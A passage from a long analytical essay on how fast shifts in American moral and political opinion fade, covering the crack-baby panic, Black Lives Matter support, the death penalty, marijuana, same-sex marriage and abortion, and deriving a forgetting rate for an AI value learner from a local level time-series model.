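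A similar scare, about babies whose mothers used crack, began during the drug panic and peaked after it. In the late 1980s, the government's drug policy director claimed that crack harmed 375,000 babies a year, about one in ten, before birth. Early studies had found severe medical problems in these babies but had not accounted for their mothers' drinking, smoking, poor diet or lack of medical care. Better studies in the early 1990s suggested that these factors explained most of the harm. Meanwhile, mothers had been arrested in about 20 states, and over 70% of respondents in a survey of 15 states wanted criminal penalties for pregnant women whose drug use harmed their babies. Goode and Ben-Yehuda expected many people to keep believing the original claim because few journalists reported the correction.

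### Who decides what was a panic

Measuring how fast moral panics fade requires a list of them, and critics object that researchers choose the cases to suit their own views. Outsiders apply the label "moral panic", as Garland notes, and the people involved would usually reject it. They may think their reaction was right and the researcher doesn't share their moral concern. Sociologists have seldom applied the term to alarms they sympathized with.

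Six months after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, several specialists on moral panics said the reaction fitted the model in most respects, but they declined to call it a panic. Garland suspects that they thought the label accurate but insensitive while the grief was so fresh. About six years after the attacks, other authors were using it. The facts about the reaction had not changed much by then, so whether people called it a panic evidently depended on when they were writing.

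Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can check at least part of the claim by comparing what campaigners said about a threat with independent evidence of its size. In *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda argue for studying both the actual conditions and how people describe them, and say that panics often exaggerate real threats. Garland agrees that researchers can measure harm with some objectivity, but says they can't measure how much moral weight it deserves in the same way.

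The drug panic shows both the value and the limits of this reply. Overall drug use had been falling for years when public concern peaked, which suggests an overreaction. But heavy cocaine use was increasing, and between 1984 and 1988 lethal cocaine overdoses rose about two and a half times in the places federal researchers tracked. Goode and Ben-Yehuda therefore give a "qualified yes" on whether it was a panic. They count it as one partly because campaigners exaggerated the dangers and hardly used the overdose figures, which would have supported their case.

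How quickly a concern fades is not a reliable test of whether it was justified. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention that global warming went from a prominent public issue to a rarely mentioned one in less than a year in the late 1980s. The drop in attention was even more extreme than for drugs, but the planet kept warming. A value learner that treated rapid fading as proof of a false alarm would have dismissed a serious problem.

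Measuring speeds, at least, doesn't require labeling anything a moral panic. A researcher could pick every problem whose share in the polls rose by, say, 20 points within a year, and record how long each rise lasted. This sample would include alarms that were justified or that persisted, which lists of recognized panics tend to leave out. The half-lives would probably be longer than the one for concern about drugs, because the drug case is well known partly for how dramatically concern collapsed.

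### Support for Black Lives Matter after June 2020

Sympathy for a group can surge and fade much as alarm about one can. In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and millions of Americans joined the protests that followed. Pew found that 67% of American adults supported the Black Lives Matter movement in June 2020, 55% that September and 52% in February 2025 (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025, *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter*). The Washington Times (2023) gives several other readings from the same series.

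| Pew survey | Support for Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | 55% |
| June 2020 | 67% |
| September 2020 | 55% |
| September 2021 | 55% |
| March 2022 | 56% |
| 2023 | 51% |
| February 2025 | 52% |

Support had risen by 12 points since 2017, and the entire rise was gone within three months. Because nothing remained of it, an exact half-life can't be calculated. But even if 3 of the 12 points had remained in September, undetected because of sampling error, the rise would have halved twice in three months, giving a half-life of six weeks. That is well below the four or five months for drugs.

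The 2017 survey is an uncertain baseline, since support could have changed before the protests began. Civiqs, another pollster, measured a rise from 45% to 53% after the murder. If Pew's figure was also below 55% in the spring of 2020, some of the gain remained in September. Support then held steady for about a year and a half before falling again by 2023. That later decline was mostly among White adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for the Black Lives Matter Movement Has Dropped Considerably*.

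*Racing Apart* (Griffin, Quasem and colleagues, 2021) compares weekly surveys by the Nationscape project from around the time of the murder with the project's last two surveys in January and early February 2021. "Net favorability" in the table is the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one.

| Nationscape measure | Before the murder | Just after | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
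| Net favorability of the police | +43 | +20 | +43 |
| Black Americans face a lot or a great deal of discrimination | 55% | 62% | 51% |
| Slavery and discrimination make it hard for Black people to advance | 47% | 52% | about 47% |

All three averages returned to their earlier level or went past it within eight months, so by the usual definition these swings were transient. But the averages within each party did not return to their earlier levels. Agreement with the last statement in the table rose from 62% to 67% among Democrats and fell from 34% to 26% among Republicans. The gap widened from 28 points to 41 while the national average hardly changed. A learner that tracked only the national average would miss this divergence, as it would with explicit attitudes to sexuality.

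Griffin and colleagues also used a panel, the VOTER Survey, in which the same people rated the movement on a scale from 0 to 100 after the 2016 election and again after the 2020 election, when six months had passed since the murder. The average rating rose from 41 to 50, while ratings of the police fell from 74 to 65. Griffin and colleagues attribute most of the change to a longer liberal shift among Democrats, which began well before 2020 and which they link to opposition to Donald Trump. The panel's two readings are too far apart to separate that shift from the effect of the protests, but the weekly surveys indicate that the protests added little that lasted, apart from the wider gap between the parties.

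Americans' broader view of racial equality changed much less. The share who thought the country had not gone far enough on equal rights for Black people was 45% in 2019, 49% in September 2020 and 43% in February 2025. People may have judged the movement by the events they were watching, and their broader view may have depended less on the news.

*A racial reckoning?* (2025) finds that not everything returned to normal, and that changes depended on the measure and the group. The share of Americans naming race relations as the top problem rose from 3.6% in May 2020 to 16.5% in June, then fell but stayed above its old level into 2021. White Democrats became more favorable to Black people relative to White people, and White Republicans less so, for the rest of 2020.

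The same study counted how often two cable channels mentioned Black Americans. On Fox News, the daily average rose from 4 in the month before the murder to 24 in the month after, then fell to 11 by September. On MSNBC, it rose from 5 to 20, then fell to 8. The increase over the earlier level therefore halved in about two months on Fox News and six weeks on MSNBC. Support for the movement fell at a similar speed, as one would expect if news coverage sustains such surges. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because protests and politicians' statements declined over the same summer.

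Studies disagree about how far implicit bias returned to its earlier level after the 2020 protests. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Examines the Effect of 2020 BLM Protests* describes research in which White Americans' racial bias dropped quickly after the protests began and had nearly returned to its old level by the end of the year. *A racial reckoning?* also finds a partial return, but concludes that implicit bias was still lower at the end of 2020. Both analyses use Project Implicit's volunteers, whose mix of ages and politics changed during those months. Even if bias returned completely, the return took longer than the drop in support for the movement and about as long as the disturbance of 2016.

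### Baby names, hashtags and moral opinions

There is far more data on fads than on panics, because thousands of fads have come and gone. Berger and Le Mens (2009), in *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes*, studied first names in France and the United States over more than 100 years. Names that became popular quickly also went out of use quickly. Berger and Le Mens found that expecting parents were more reluctant to choose a name whose popularity had recently risen sharply, because they saw fads as undesirable.

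If moral opinions followed the same rule, a learner could estimate how long a change would last from how fast it began. In *Why Things Become Unpopular* (2009), Berger suggests the finding should extend to other choices that signal identity, including joining a social movement. The surge in support for Black Lives Matter fits this suggestion. The concern about drugs also fits, although naming a national problem to a pollster signals little about a person's identity.

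Some rapid moral changes don't fade quickly. Approval of interracial marriage kept rising after its jump in the mid-1990s, and support for same-sex marriage grew unusually fast for two decades. Rapid growth may be a reason for a value learner to be cautious, but it would have been wrong for a learner to discount these two changes because they grew quickly.

Names also differ from opinions in that people rarely abandon their own name when it goes out of fashion. A name declines because new parents choose other names, which is more like cohort replacement than people changing their minds, so the data don't show whether people later drop something they have adopted. Dislike of fads may also not fully explain why names that rise fast tend to fall fast. In simulations where names spread like an infection, with some delay and memory, fast rises lead to fast falls even if nobody objects to popular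 names. Moral opinions could spread that way too, but people also have reasons for them and can keep a view they find convincing after it has become common.

Studies of online attention measure still shorter periods. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the 50 most popular hashtags on Twitter. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. They found a similar acceleration in other records of public attention, including older ones such as books and movie ticket sales.

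A hashtag can drop out of the top 50 while the concern behind it persists, so these hours don't measure the half-life of a moral opinion. Support for Black Lives Matter took weeks or months to fall, and views on racial equality barely moved. The acceleration matters more for salience. If public attention now moves on faster than in 1989, the four or five months measured for drugs may be too long for a present-day panic. A learner that relied on social media would also receive more of these short bursts in a year than one that relied on polls, and each would bring a lot of evidence in a few days. If the learner discounted evidence only by its age, it would give all those posts full weight at first, even if a few very active users wrote them.

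## Slow swings that looked like lasting change

Support for the death penalty in the United States rose for 28 years and then fell for 32. Each phase lasted about twice as long as the average series in Smith's census of GSS questions. During the rise, support grew by 1.4 points a year, as fast as approval of interracial marriage. An observer in 1994 could not have told from the length or speed of the rise that most of it would disappear. Gallup's polls also show reversals in opinion on marijuana and same-sex relationships, including some that began only in the past few years.

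| Gallup question | Period | Share in favor | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | 1936–1966 | 58% → 42% | −0.5 |
| | 1966–1994 | 42% → 80% | +1.4 |
| | 1994–2026 | 80% → 49% | −1.0 |
| Legal marijuana | 1969–1977 | 12% → 28% | +2.0 |
| | 1977–1985 | 28% → 23% | −0.6 |
| | 1985–1995 | 23% → 25% | +0.2 |
| | 1995–2023 | 25% → 70% | +1.6 |
| | 2023–2025 | 70% → 64% | −3.0 |
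| Legal same-sex marriage | 1996–2022 | 27% → 71% | +1.7 |
| | 2023–2026 | 71% → 65% | −2.0 |
| Gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | 2001–2022 | 40% → 71% | +1.5 |
| | 2022–2026 | 71% → 62% | −2.3 |

The speeds for the last few years are much less certain than the others, because a sampling error of a few points changes the estimated speed more over a short period.

### Sixty years of opinion on the death penalty

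When Gallup first asked about the death penalty for murder in 1936, 58% were in favor. *U.S. Support for Death Penalty Holds Above Majority Level* (AllSides, 2020) reprints Gallup's account of what followed. Legal challenges multiplied in the 1960s, and in 1966 opponents outnumbered supporters for the only time. The Supreme Court struck down the states' death penalty laws in 1972 and upheld revised ones in 1976. Support peaked in 1994, when many Americans were worried about crime. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports the latest figure as 49%, the first below half since 1971.

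By 2026, 31 of the 38 points gained since 1966 had gone. By the usual definition, this was a transient swing, but one that took 60 years. Assuming that support decays toward 42%, the half-life of the rise is

32 × 0.693 / ln(38/7) ≈ 13 years,

which is more than thirty times the four or five months for concern about drugs after 1989. As with drugs, the result depends on the assumed normal level. If that was 49% rather than 42%, nothing of the rise is left.

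*American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) reports that campaigners against the death penalty see the decline as a fundamental shift. They may be right, but supporters could have said the same in 1994 about a rise that had lasted almost as long. Gallup conducted the latest survey shortly after a failed execution in Tennessee, so part of the three-point drop since 2025 could be a short-lived reaction or, equally, sampling error.

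A second Gallup question suggests that the long decline is real. The share of Americans who consider the death penalty morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2006 to 52% in May 2026, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). This decline is also about one point a year. The 2026 survey took place months before the one that found 49% in favor.

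Pew's recent surveys show no such decline. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report 65% in favor in September 2019, 60% in April 2021 and 66% in July 2026. Pew's figures differ from Gallup's mostly because of the survey method. Pew asked the question both online and by telephone three times in 2019 and 2020, and support was 9 to 13 points higher online. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they favor executions.

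But a constant difference between methods should not affect the trend, so the two organizations disagree about whether support is still falling. A single low reading can also mislead. In Pew's telephone series, support fell from 56% in 2015 to 49% in 2016, but was back up to 54% in 2018.

Generational replacement explains part of the long decline, but the estimated share depends on the poll. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that in Gallup's 2025 data, 41% of adults under 35 and 46% of those aged 35 to 54 favored the death penalty. Since overall support was 52%, support among older people must have been well above 60%. A 25-point gap between people entering adulthood and people dying would lower support by 0.5 points a year, half the actual rate of decline. In Pew's online panel, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults is only 8 points, which would lower support by less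 than 0.2 points a year.

Some people evidently changed their minds as well. In 2011, 52% of adults under 30 supported the death penalty. By 2025 these people were in their thirties and early forties, and support in the two age groups that include them was 41% and 46%.

### Two decades without progress on marijuana

Support for legal marijuana more than doubled in the eight years to 1977, according to the Gallup readings in Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025*. It then slipped, with a small net loss over the 18 years to 1995, and did not pass its 1977 level again until 2000. Support rose by 45 percentage points in the 28 years after 1995, but an observer in 1995 could reasonably have concluded that legalization was a passing enthusiasm of the 1970s.

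Even with hindsight, it is unclear whether the rise of the 1970s lasted. Gallup found 23% support in 1985, so 11 of the 16 points gained since 1969 remained. But in the GSS, a 12-point rise during the 1970s had disappeared by the early 1990s. Gallup's table has no readings between 1985 and 1995, so it may have missed the lowest point. A learner could therefore have classed the same rise as lasting or temporary, depending on which survey it used.

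Gallup reports that support for legalizing cannabis was between 68% and 70% from 2020 to 2024, then fell to 64% in October 2025. Republican support dropped 13 points in a year, while 85% of Democrats and 66% of independents remained in favor. Cannabis Business Times' *GOP Support for Cannabis Legalization Dwindles to 40% Under Trump* quotes Gallup's observation that Republicans have also retreated from more progressive views on other issues.

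### The rise and recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relationships

Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared trends in 483 attitude questions from the GSS and 187 from the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey. No attitude had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. In the GSS, that support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, or 1.7 points a year, the same pace as in Gallup's polls.

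The earlier record gave little sign of this change. Attitudes to gay rights began to improve only in 1992, after a long decline. Rosenfeld links the turn to Bill Clinton's presidential campaign, in which he promised gay rights, and to the growing number of people who told friends and relatives that they were gay. As late as 2008, when 39% of adults favored same-sex marriage, some scholars still thought legalization so unlikely that campaigning for it might backfire.

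Allen Downey, who wrote about these trends in the book *Probably Overthinking It*, used General Social Survey data to separate the effect of newer generations replacing older ones from the effect of people changing their minds. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations were wrong fell by about 46 points between 1987 and 2018. In Downey's model, it would have fallen by 12 points if only the mix of generations had changed, and by 29 if only views within each generation had changed. The two figures don't add up to 46 because the model is nonlinear. Generational replacement alone would therefore have lowered the share by about 0.4 points a year.

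According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the recent decline is concentrated among Republicans:

| Share of each group | Same-sex marriage, 2022 → 2026 | Relations morally acceptable, 2022 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% → 65% | 71% → 62% |
| Democrats | 87% → 87% | no meaningful change, now 81% |
| Independents | 73% → 67% | 72% → 64% |
| Republicans | 55% → 37% | 56% → 35% |

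If about 30% of the population is Republican, 40% independent and 30% Democratic, the 18-point fall among Republicans lowered national support for same-sex marriage by about 5 points, and the 6-point fall among independents lowered it by about 2. The total is slightly more than the measured drop of 6 points, but sampling error and small changes in the size of each group could explain the difference.

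According to Lotz, Republican support for same-sex marriage is back where it was in 2015, when the Supreme Court recognized such marriages nationwide. Support rose 18 points in about six years, then fell by the same amount in four. The loss of 4.5 points a year is more than twice the most that generational replacement could produce. So either many Republicans changed their minds, or the party gained opponents of same-sex marriage and lost supporters of it, or both. Gallup's annual polls can't separate these explanations because they survey different people each year.

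### Three readings of the decline

National support for same-sex marriage has fallen for three or four years, undoing about a seventh of its rise since 1996. An observer in 2026 could interpret this decline in at least three ways.

It may be a pause, like the one in support for marijuana after 1977. Attitudes within each generation would stay about level for some years, while generational replacement would keep adding about 0.4 points a year. Eventually, people would start changing their minds in a liberal direction again.

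Or the parties may be re-sorting, with Republicans changing their answers to match their party's current position, or choosing their party according to their views, while no one else changes. Gallup's Jeffrey Jones told Lotz that the 2024 election campaign could have contributed to the change. If the parties are re-sorting, the national decline has a limit. If Republican support fell to 22%, its 2004 level, the national figure would drop another 4.5 points, to about 60%.

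The last possibility is that a long reversal has begun, like the decline in support for the death penalty after 1994. In that case, Democrats, independents and young adults would move as well. The table shows roughly what Gallup would find under each possibility.

| Reading | Support for same-sex marriage in 2031 | In 2036 | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with replacement continuing | 67% | 69% | Level or rising |
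| Partisan re-sorting | 60–65% | 60–65% | Level |
| Reversal at the death penalty's pace (1 point a year) | 60% | 55% | Falling |
| Reversal at the pace since 2023 (2 points a year) | 55% | 45% | Falling |

A result of 61% in 2031 would fit both re-sorting and a slow reversal, because the margin of error is 4 points. Figures for Democrats could help, but a typical Gallup poll includes only about 300 of them, so their margin is also at least 4 points. Telling the two apart may take ten years, and even then a long pause could follow a real decline.

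The present evidence fits re-sorting best, since Republicans account for most of the drop on same-sex marriage and nearly all of the drop on marijuana. The fit is imperfect because independents have also become less accepting. The share of Republicans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026, but acceptance also appears to have dropped among independents and Democrats in the past year, after several stable years. The rise in implicit bias after 2020, which was strongest among the young, also suggests something broader than party loyalty. If Democrats also become less accepting of same-sex marriage, the case for a long reversal will be much stronger.

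### Abortion and thermostatic opinion

Attitudes to abortion have swung for fifty years but ended up close to where they started. Rosenfeld notes that 48.9% of Americans in 1972 thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016, a net fall of about 0.1 points a year.

*Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* helps explain why the swings did not turn into a trend. The study counted in how many of six situations each GSS respondent would allow abortion, then modeled the answers by age, survey year and generation. Removing survey year reduced the model's explanatory power by about 53%, removing age by 13% and removing generation by only 7%. Generations differed by at most 0.3 situations out of six, and the most liberal were the Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964. As they die, generational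 replacement will not steadily make opinion more liberal.

People also became slightly more conservative about abortion after the age of about 40. The model predicts that a 25-year-old would allow it in 4.0 of the six situations and an 80-year-old in 3.6. In a single survey, this effect of age looks like a gap between generations. A learner that treated it as a generation gap would wrongly predict that opinion will become more liberal as older people die.

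One possible cause of such swings is thermostatic opinion, in which the public moves against the direction of policy. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, although the temperature it is set to never changes. In the same way, people may ask for stricter laws when the law seems too lenient, and for more lenient ones once politicians have tightened it. What they want to change is the difference between the policy they prefer, P*, and the actual policy, P:

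demand for change = P* − P

Suppose the average person prefers a strictness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the law stands at 40. Demand for stricter law is 20. If the legislature raises strictness to 70, demand falls to −10, and in polls the public will seem to have turned against strict laws. But the preferred strictness, P*, is still 60. A learner that treated the polls as a direct record of values would infer a change that did not happen.

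Abortion provides some evidence for this mechanism. In 2022 the Supreme Court removed the national right to abortion, and support for legal abortion was higher that year than in any earlier GSS round. The GSS had completed only 17% of its interviews when the ruling came out, and a draft had leaked more than seven weeks earlier, so most respondents could have been reacting to the ruling or the draft. The study also suggests a thermostatic response in the 1990s, after several Supreme Court abortion rulings between 1989 and 1992. But support rose after *Roe v. Wade*, although a thermostatic response would have lowered it.

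For a thermostatic swing to last decades, the public or the government has to react slowly. Suppose that policy moves toward P* at a rate a, but the demand that drives it reflects the policy of τ years earlier:

dP/dt = a × (P* − P(t − τ))

If the product a × τ is below about 0.37, policy approaches P* smoothly. Above that, policy overshoots P*, and demand for change swings from one side to the other. The swings die out as long as a × τ is below π/2 (about 1.57). At π/2 they continue at a constant size, and each full cycle takes 4τ. Support for the death penalty has taken 60 years to go from a low in 1966 to near that level again, so constant swings of this length would require a delay of 15 years. When swings die out, each cycle takes longer than 4τ, so a shorter delay could produce a 60-year cycle.

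Such a delay is possible with the death penalty, since appeals can hold up executions for years, but it only partly fits the history. Support began rising before the Supreme Court struck down the states' laws in 1972, and kept rising for 18 years after the Court allowed executions to resume. Concern about crime is a simpler explanation for the peak. The federal government and some states now want to use the death penalty more widely, which should lower support if opinion is thermostatic. Support has fallen in Gallup's polls but not in Pew's.

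Same-sex marriage fits the thermostat model even less well. In the six years after the Supreme Court recognized it nationwide in 2015, Republican support rose by 18 points instead of falling. The later decline began under a Democratic president, which fits the model, but it continued after a Republican administration started moving policy in a conservative direction in 2025.

A value learner could reduce errors of this kind by keeping a record of the law and asking people what the law should be, rather than whether it should become stricter. Some errors would remain, because people may still react to the latest news about policy when they answer. What a question refers to can also change over time. Rosenfeld gives the example of the Vietnam War. The share of Americans who said the country should have stayed out rose from 22.5% in 1964 to 56.9% in 1972, while the war was going badly, but people's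 views about when a war is justified need not have changed.

### Whether generational change shows what will last

If the length and speed of a moral change can't show whether it will last, its source might, because a shift caused by younger generations replacing older ones is harder to reverse than one caused by people changing their minds. Downey relied partly on this reasoning in 2023, when Gallup reported that moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations had dropped from 71% to 64% in one year.

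Downey offered to bet that the next reading would be at least 3 points higher, and wrote that a rise of 7 to 10 points would not be surprising. Downey argued that about 1 point of the drop was a return to the long-term trend, since the 2022 figure was a record high, and that another 4 or 5 points were within normal year-to-year variation. That left 1 or 2 points that might be a real shift. Downey also expected younger people to keep replacing older, less accepting ones, and thought people who had become more tolerant were unlikely to go back, because the range of beings that people care about has historically tended to expand.

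Acceptance did not rebound. It stayed at about 64% for the next two years and was 62% in 2026. Most of the drop was real, not a fluke of one low reading, because the average of four surveys has a margin of error of only about 2 points.

By Downey's estimate, generational replacement added about 0.4 points a year, so it would have needed seven or eight years to add the 3 points forecast for one year. The forecast depended mainly on assuming that the drop was noise and that people who change their minds rarely change back. People changing their minds had contributed more than twice as much as replacement to the earlier rise, so most of that rise could be reversed. The failure of the one-year forecast weakens the second assumption, but it doesn't refute the expectation that acceptance will be higher in 20 years.

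American opinion on premarital sex has changed mostly from one generation to the next. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, finds that the share of Americans who consider it always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to 20% in 2024, or 0.5 points a year. The share was over 70% among people born in 1900 and is close to 10% among those born in the 2000s. After accounting for generations, Downey estimates that opposition rose by about 8 points between 1980 and 2000, a period that included the AIDS epidemic and the growth of the religious right. This rise did not stop the long decline.

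Together with abortion, these examples suggest that, roughly, opinion moves more steadily on issues where generations differ more. Generations differ most on premarital sex, where opinion has moved steadily, and hardly at all on abortion, where it has gone back and forth. Same-sex relations lie in between. Generations differ a lot on them, but an even larger share of the change came from people changing their minds, and attitudes have partly reversed.

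Three issues are too few to establish a rule, and interracial marriage is a counterexample. The rise in approval of it also depended on people changing their minds, yet it has not reversed in more than sixty years. Support for the death penalty rose just as fast from 1966 to 1994, so that rise must have depended on people changing their minds too. An observer in 1994 could have worked out that both trends depended on this, but not that only support for the death penalty would reverse. The generational share therefore indicates how much of a change is hard to undo quickly, but not what will happen to the rest.

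### Forecasting from arguments

Another approach looks at the reasons people give for an opinion. Liberals and conservatives both care about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority or purity persuade mainly conservatives. An opinion that people can easily defend with the widely accepted kinds of argument should therefore win converts on both sides and keep spreading. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned this theory into forecasts by measuring what they call an opinion's argument advantage:

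1. Participants answer a yes/no moral question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder.
2. They get a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly," and tick those that justify their own answer. Then they tick those they expect the other side to use.
3. For each widely accepted argument, the researchers subtract the share of participants who applied it to "no" from the share who applied it to "yes."
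4. The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes." It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that "no" has the advantage.

For example, if 50% of participants connect fairness with "yes" and 20% connect it with "no," fairness contributes a difference of 0.3. Supporters and opponents of an opinion produce nearly the same scores, as do men and women, and people of different ages. So the score does not measure how much participants like an opinion.

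Strimling and colleagues turned scores into forecasts by assuming that the logit of an opinion's popularity y, ln(y/(1 − y)), changes by a constant amount each year and that this amount depends linearly on the argument advantage. They estimated the relationship from past GSS trends. A yearly change of 0.05 in the logit moves support by about 1.3 percentage points at 50% support but only 0.5 points at 90%, so the predicted change slows as an opinion approaches unanimity.

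Across 35 moral policies, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the past trend in support, so argument advantage accounts for about 62% of the variation between trends. Prediction is a harder test than fitting past trends, and Strimling and colleagues published forecasts for 102 opinions before NORC released the 2021 GSS, which included questions on 60 of them.

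| Result for the 2021 GSS | Argument advantage | Continuation of past trend |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, all 60 opinions | 68% | 60% |
| Correct direction, without 14 tied to major events | 76% | 61% |
| Share of variation in change explained, all 60 | 13% | 11% |
| Share explained, without the 14 | 39% | 15% |

Guessing would get half of the directions right. If the 60 opinions were independent, the chance of guessing at least 68% correctly would be about 1 in 300. But many of the opinions concern closely related topics, so the evidence is weaker than that. The forecasts were still clearly better than assuming no change, which was the test the researchers had set in advance. They were clearly better than continuing past trends only after the researchers left out the 14 opinions.

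Those 14 concerned police violence, society's treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate military rule. In an analysis they had not originally planned, Strimling and colleagues linked the 14 to the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. This explanation of the errors is sensible, but a learner cannot predict which issues the next major event will affect, so 68% is a better guide to its likely success than 76%. The change of survey method in 2021 may also have added errors to every forecast.

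The forecasts extend to 2030, so later GSS rounds can check them further, at least on individual issues. Analyzing data up to 2024, Downey finds that opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020. This goes against the theory, whose supporters have used gay rights as a leading example of an issue where the liberal side gains quickly because it has the better arguments. Opposition to premarital sex, at about 20% in 2024, shows no similar reversal. The 2022 high in support for legal abortion fits a liberal trend but could also be a reaction to the Supreme Court's decision that year. Three issues are far too few to update the 68%, and the later rounds also have methodological problems.

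The split between the parties is harder to reconcile with the theory, which implies that liberals and conservatives should move in the same direction. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes the long-term record that way. But since 2022, Republican support for same-sex marriage has fallen by 18 points while Democratic support has stayed the same. Arguments that persuade both sides cannot have caused this. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out politicians' statements and other events, but they expect the effects of events to be temporary and those of arguments to accumulate.

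On the death penalty, that expectation would have taken decades to come true. A fixed argument advantage cannot make support rise by 38 points and then fall by 31. Perhaps the arguments changed, and high crime rates in the 1980s and early 1990s made preventing harm seem like a reason for executions as well as against them. Or other influences may have outweighed the arguments for 28 years. The researchers measured argument advantage only recently, so nobody knows what the score would have been in 1980. In that year, a learner using today's arguments to predict opinion on the death penalty could have been wrong about the direction for another 14 years.

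## How measured speeds translate into a forgetting rate

A value learner can calculate its forgetting factor, λ, from the typical size of lasting changes in a year and the typical size of temporary disturbances. The calculation uses a simple model of opinion that the economist John Muth analyzed in 1960. With lasting changes of 1.1 points a year, the average speed of the steady GSS trends, the model gives a half-life of about one year if sampling error is the only disturbance, and about 3.3 years if opinion also swings temporarily by 5 points. These results depend on the model, which fits steady trends poorly and gives the wrong answer when temporary swings last for years.

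### The local level model

The local level model splits each survey result, y, into a lasting level, μ, and a temporary disturbance, ε. From one year to the next, the level takes a random step, η:

survey result: y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

next year's level: μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η(t)

A step stays in the level permanently unless later steps cancel it. A disturbance affects one survey and is gone by the next. Suppose 50% of people approve of a practice. If a court ruling convinces another 1% for good and a news story sways another 4% for a few months, that year's survey finds 55% and the next one 51%. In the model, steps and disturbances are as likely to go up as down, and past ones don't help predict future ones.

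The signal-to-noise ratio, q, is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the disturbances. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so typical steps of 1 point and typical disturbances of 5 points give q = 1/25 = 0.04. Shephard (2013) notes in *Martingale unobserved component models* that rescaling the data leaves q unchanged. Because λ depends only on q, it stays the same if the steps and disturbances in opinion both double in size.

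Milton Friedman had estimated people's permanent income, the part they can count on, with an average of past incomes whose weights declined exponentially. According to the lecture series QuantEcon, Friedman's justification was informal, and Muth asked under what conditions this average would be the best possible forecast, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. He found that it is best when income follows the local level model. *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* (Lang, 1987) shows that the statistician Herman Wold's 1938 thesis already contained this result as a special case. Because the local level model contains no trend, the same forecast is best for next year and for 20 years from now.

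The best weights follow from comparing two uncertainties each year:

1. Before a new survey, the error of the old estimate has some variance, p. The survey's disturbance has variance σ².
2. The more uncertain the old estimate is, the more weight the survey should get. Its best weight is K = p/(p + σ²).
3. Combining the two reduces the variance of the error to K × σ².
4. Over the next year the level takes another step, which raises the variance to p = K × σ² + (variance of a step).
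5. After enough surveys, p is the same every year. Putting step 4 into step 2 and dividing by σ² gives K² + qK − q = 0.

The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2, and λ = 1 − K.

The gain, K, is the share of the gap between the old estimate and the latest survey that the learner adopts. If lasting change never happened, q and K would be 0, and the learner should forget nothing. If there were no disturbances, K would be 1, and the learner should use the latest survey as its estimate.

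A rule of thumb is accurate enough for most purposes when q is below about 1:

half-life in years ≈ 0.69 × (typical disturbance ÷ typical yearly step)

Because q = (1 − λ)²/λ, anyone who picks a λ also implicitly assumes a q. With yearly steps of 1.1 points, λ = 0.9 is right only if disturbances have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

### How well the model matches attitude data

Statisticians classify the local level model as an ARIMA(0,1,1). The middle number means that the model uses changes between surveys instead of levels, and the last number means that each change also reflects the previous disturbance as it disappears. Charlesworth and colleagues used an automatic procedure to choose a model for each of Project Implicit's monthly series. It selected this form for explicit attitudes to transgender people, and the same form with a seasonal pattern added for implicit attitudes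 to body weight and explicit attitudes to skin tone.

The other 11 of the 14 series needed a more complicated model, and the models for three of the 14 included a steady slope. The transgender series also had only five years of data, and short series rarely justify a complicated model. So the local level model is a reasonable first approximation for attitudes, but the data seldom favor it when a series is long enough to show more structure. Knowing the model's form also isn't enough to determine λ, which depends on an estimated coefficient.

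Lasting steps and temporary disturbances both make survey results more variable, but *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* points out that they should change the learning rate in opposite directions. When results become more erratic, a learner should forget faster if lasting change has sped up and more slowly if disturbances have grown. The order of the results helps to distinguish these cases, because the change after a disturbance tends to go the other way, while a lasting step has no such effect. In the local level model, the correlation between consecutive changes is −1/(q + 2), which is −0.5 without lasting steps and approaches 0 as disturbances become negligible.

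In principle, a researcher could therefore estimate λ directly from a single series, but this takes a lot of data. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the estimate is √((1 − λ²)/n) for n surveys. If the true λ were 0.81, the 95% range from 30 annual surveys would run from about 0.60 to 1, or from a half-life of 1.4 years to no forgetting. Using speeds measured across many questions avoids this shortage of data, but it requires assuming that the questions are alike.

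### Two worked cases

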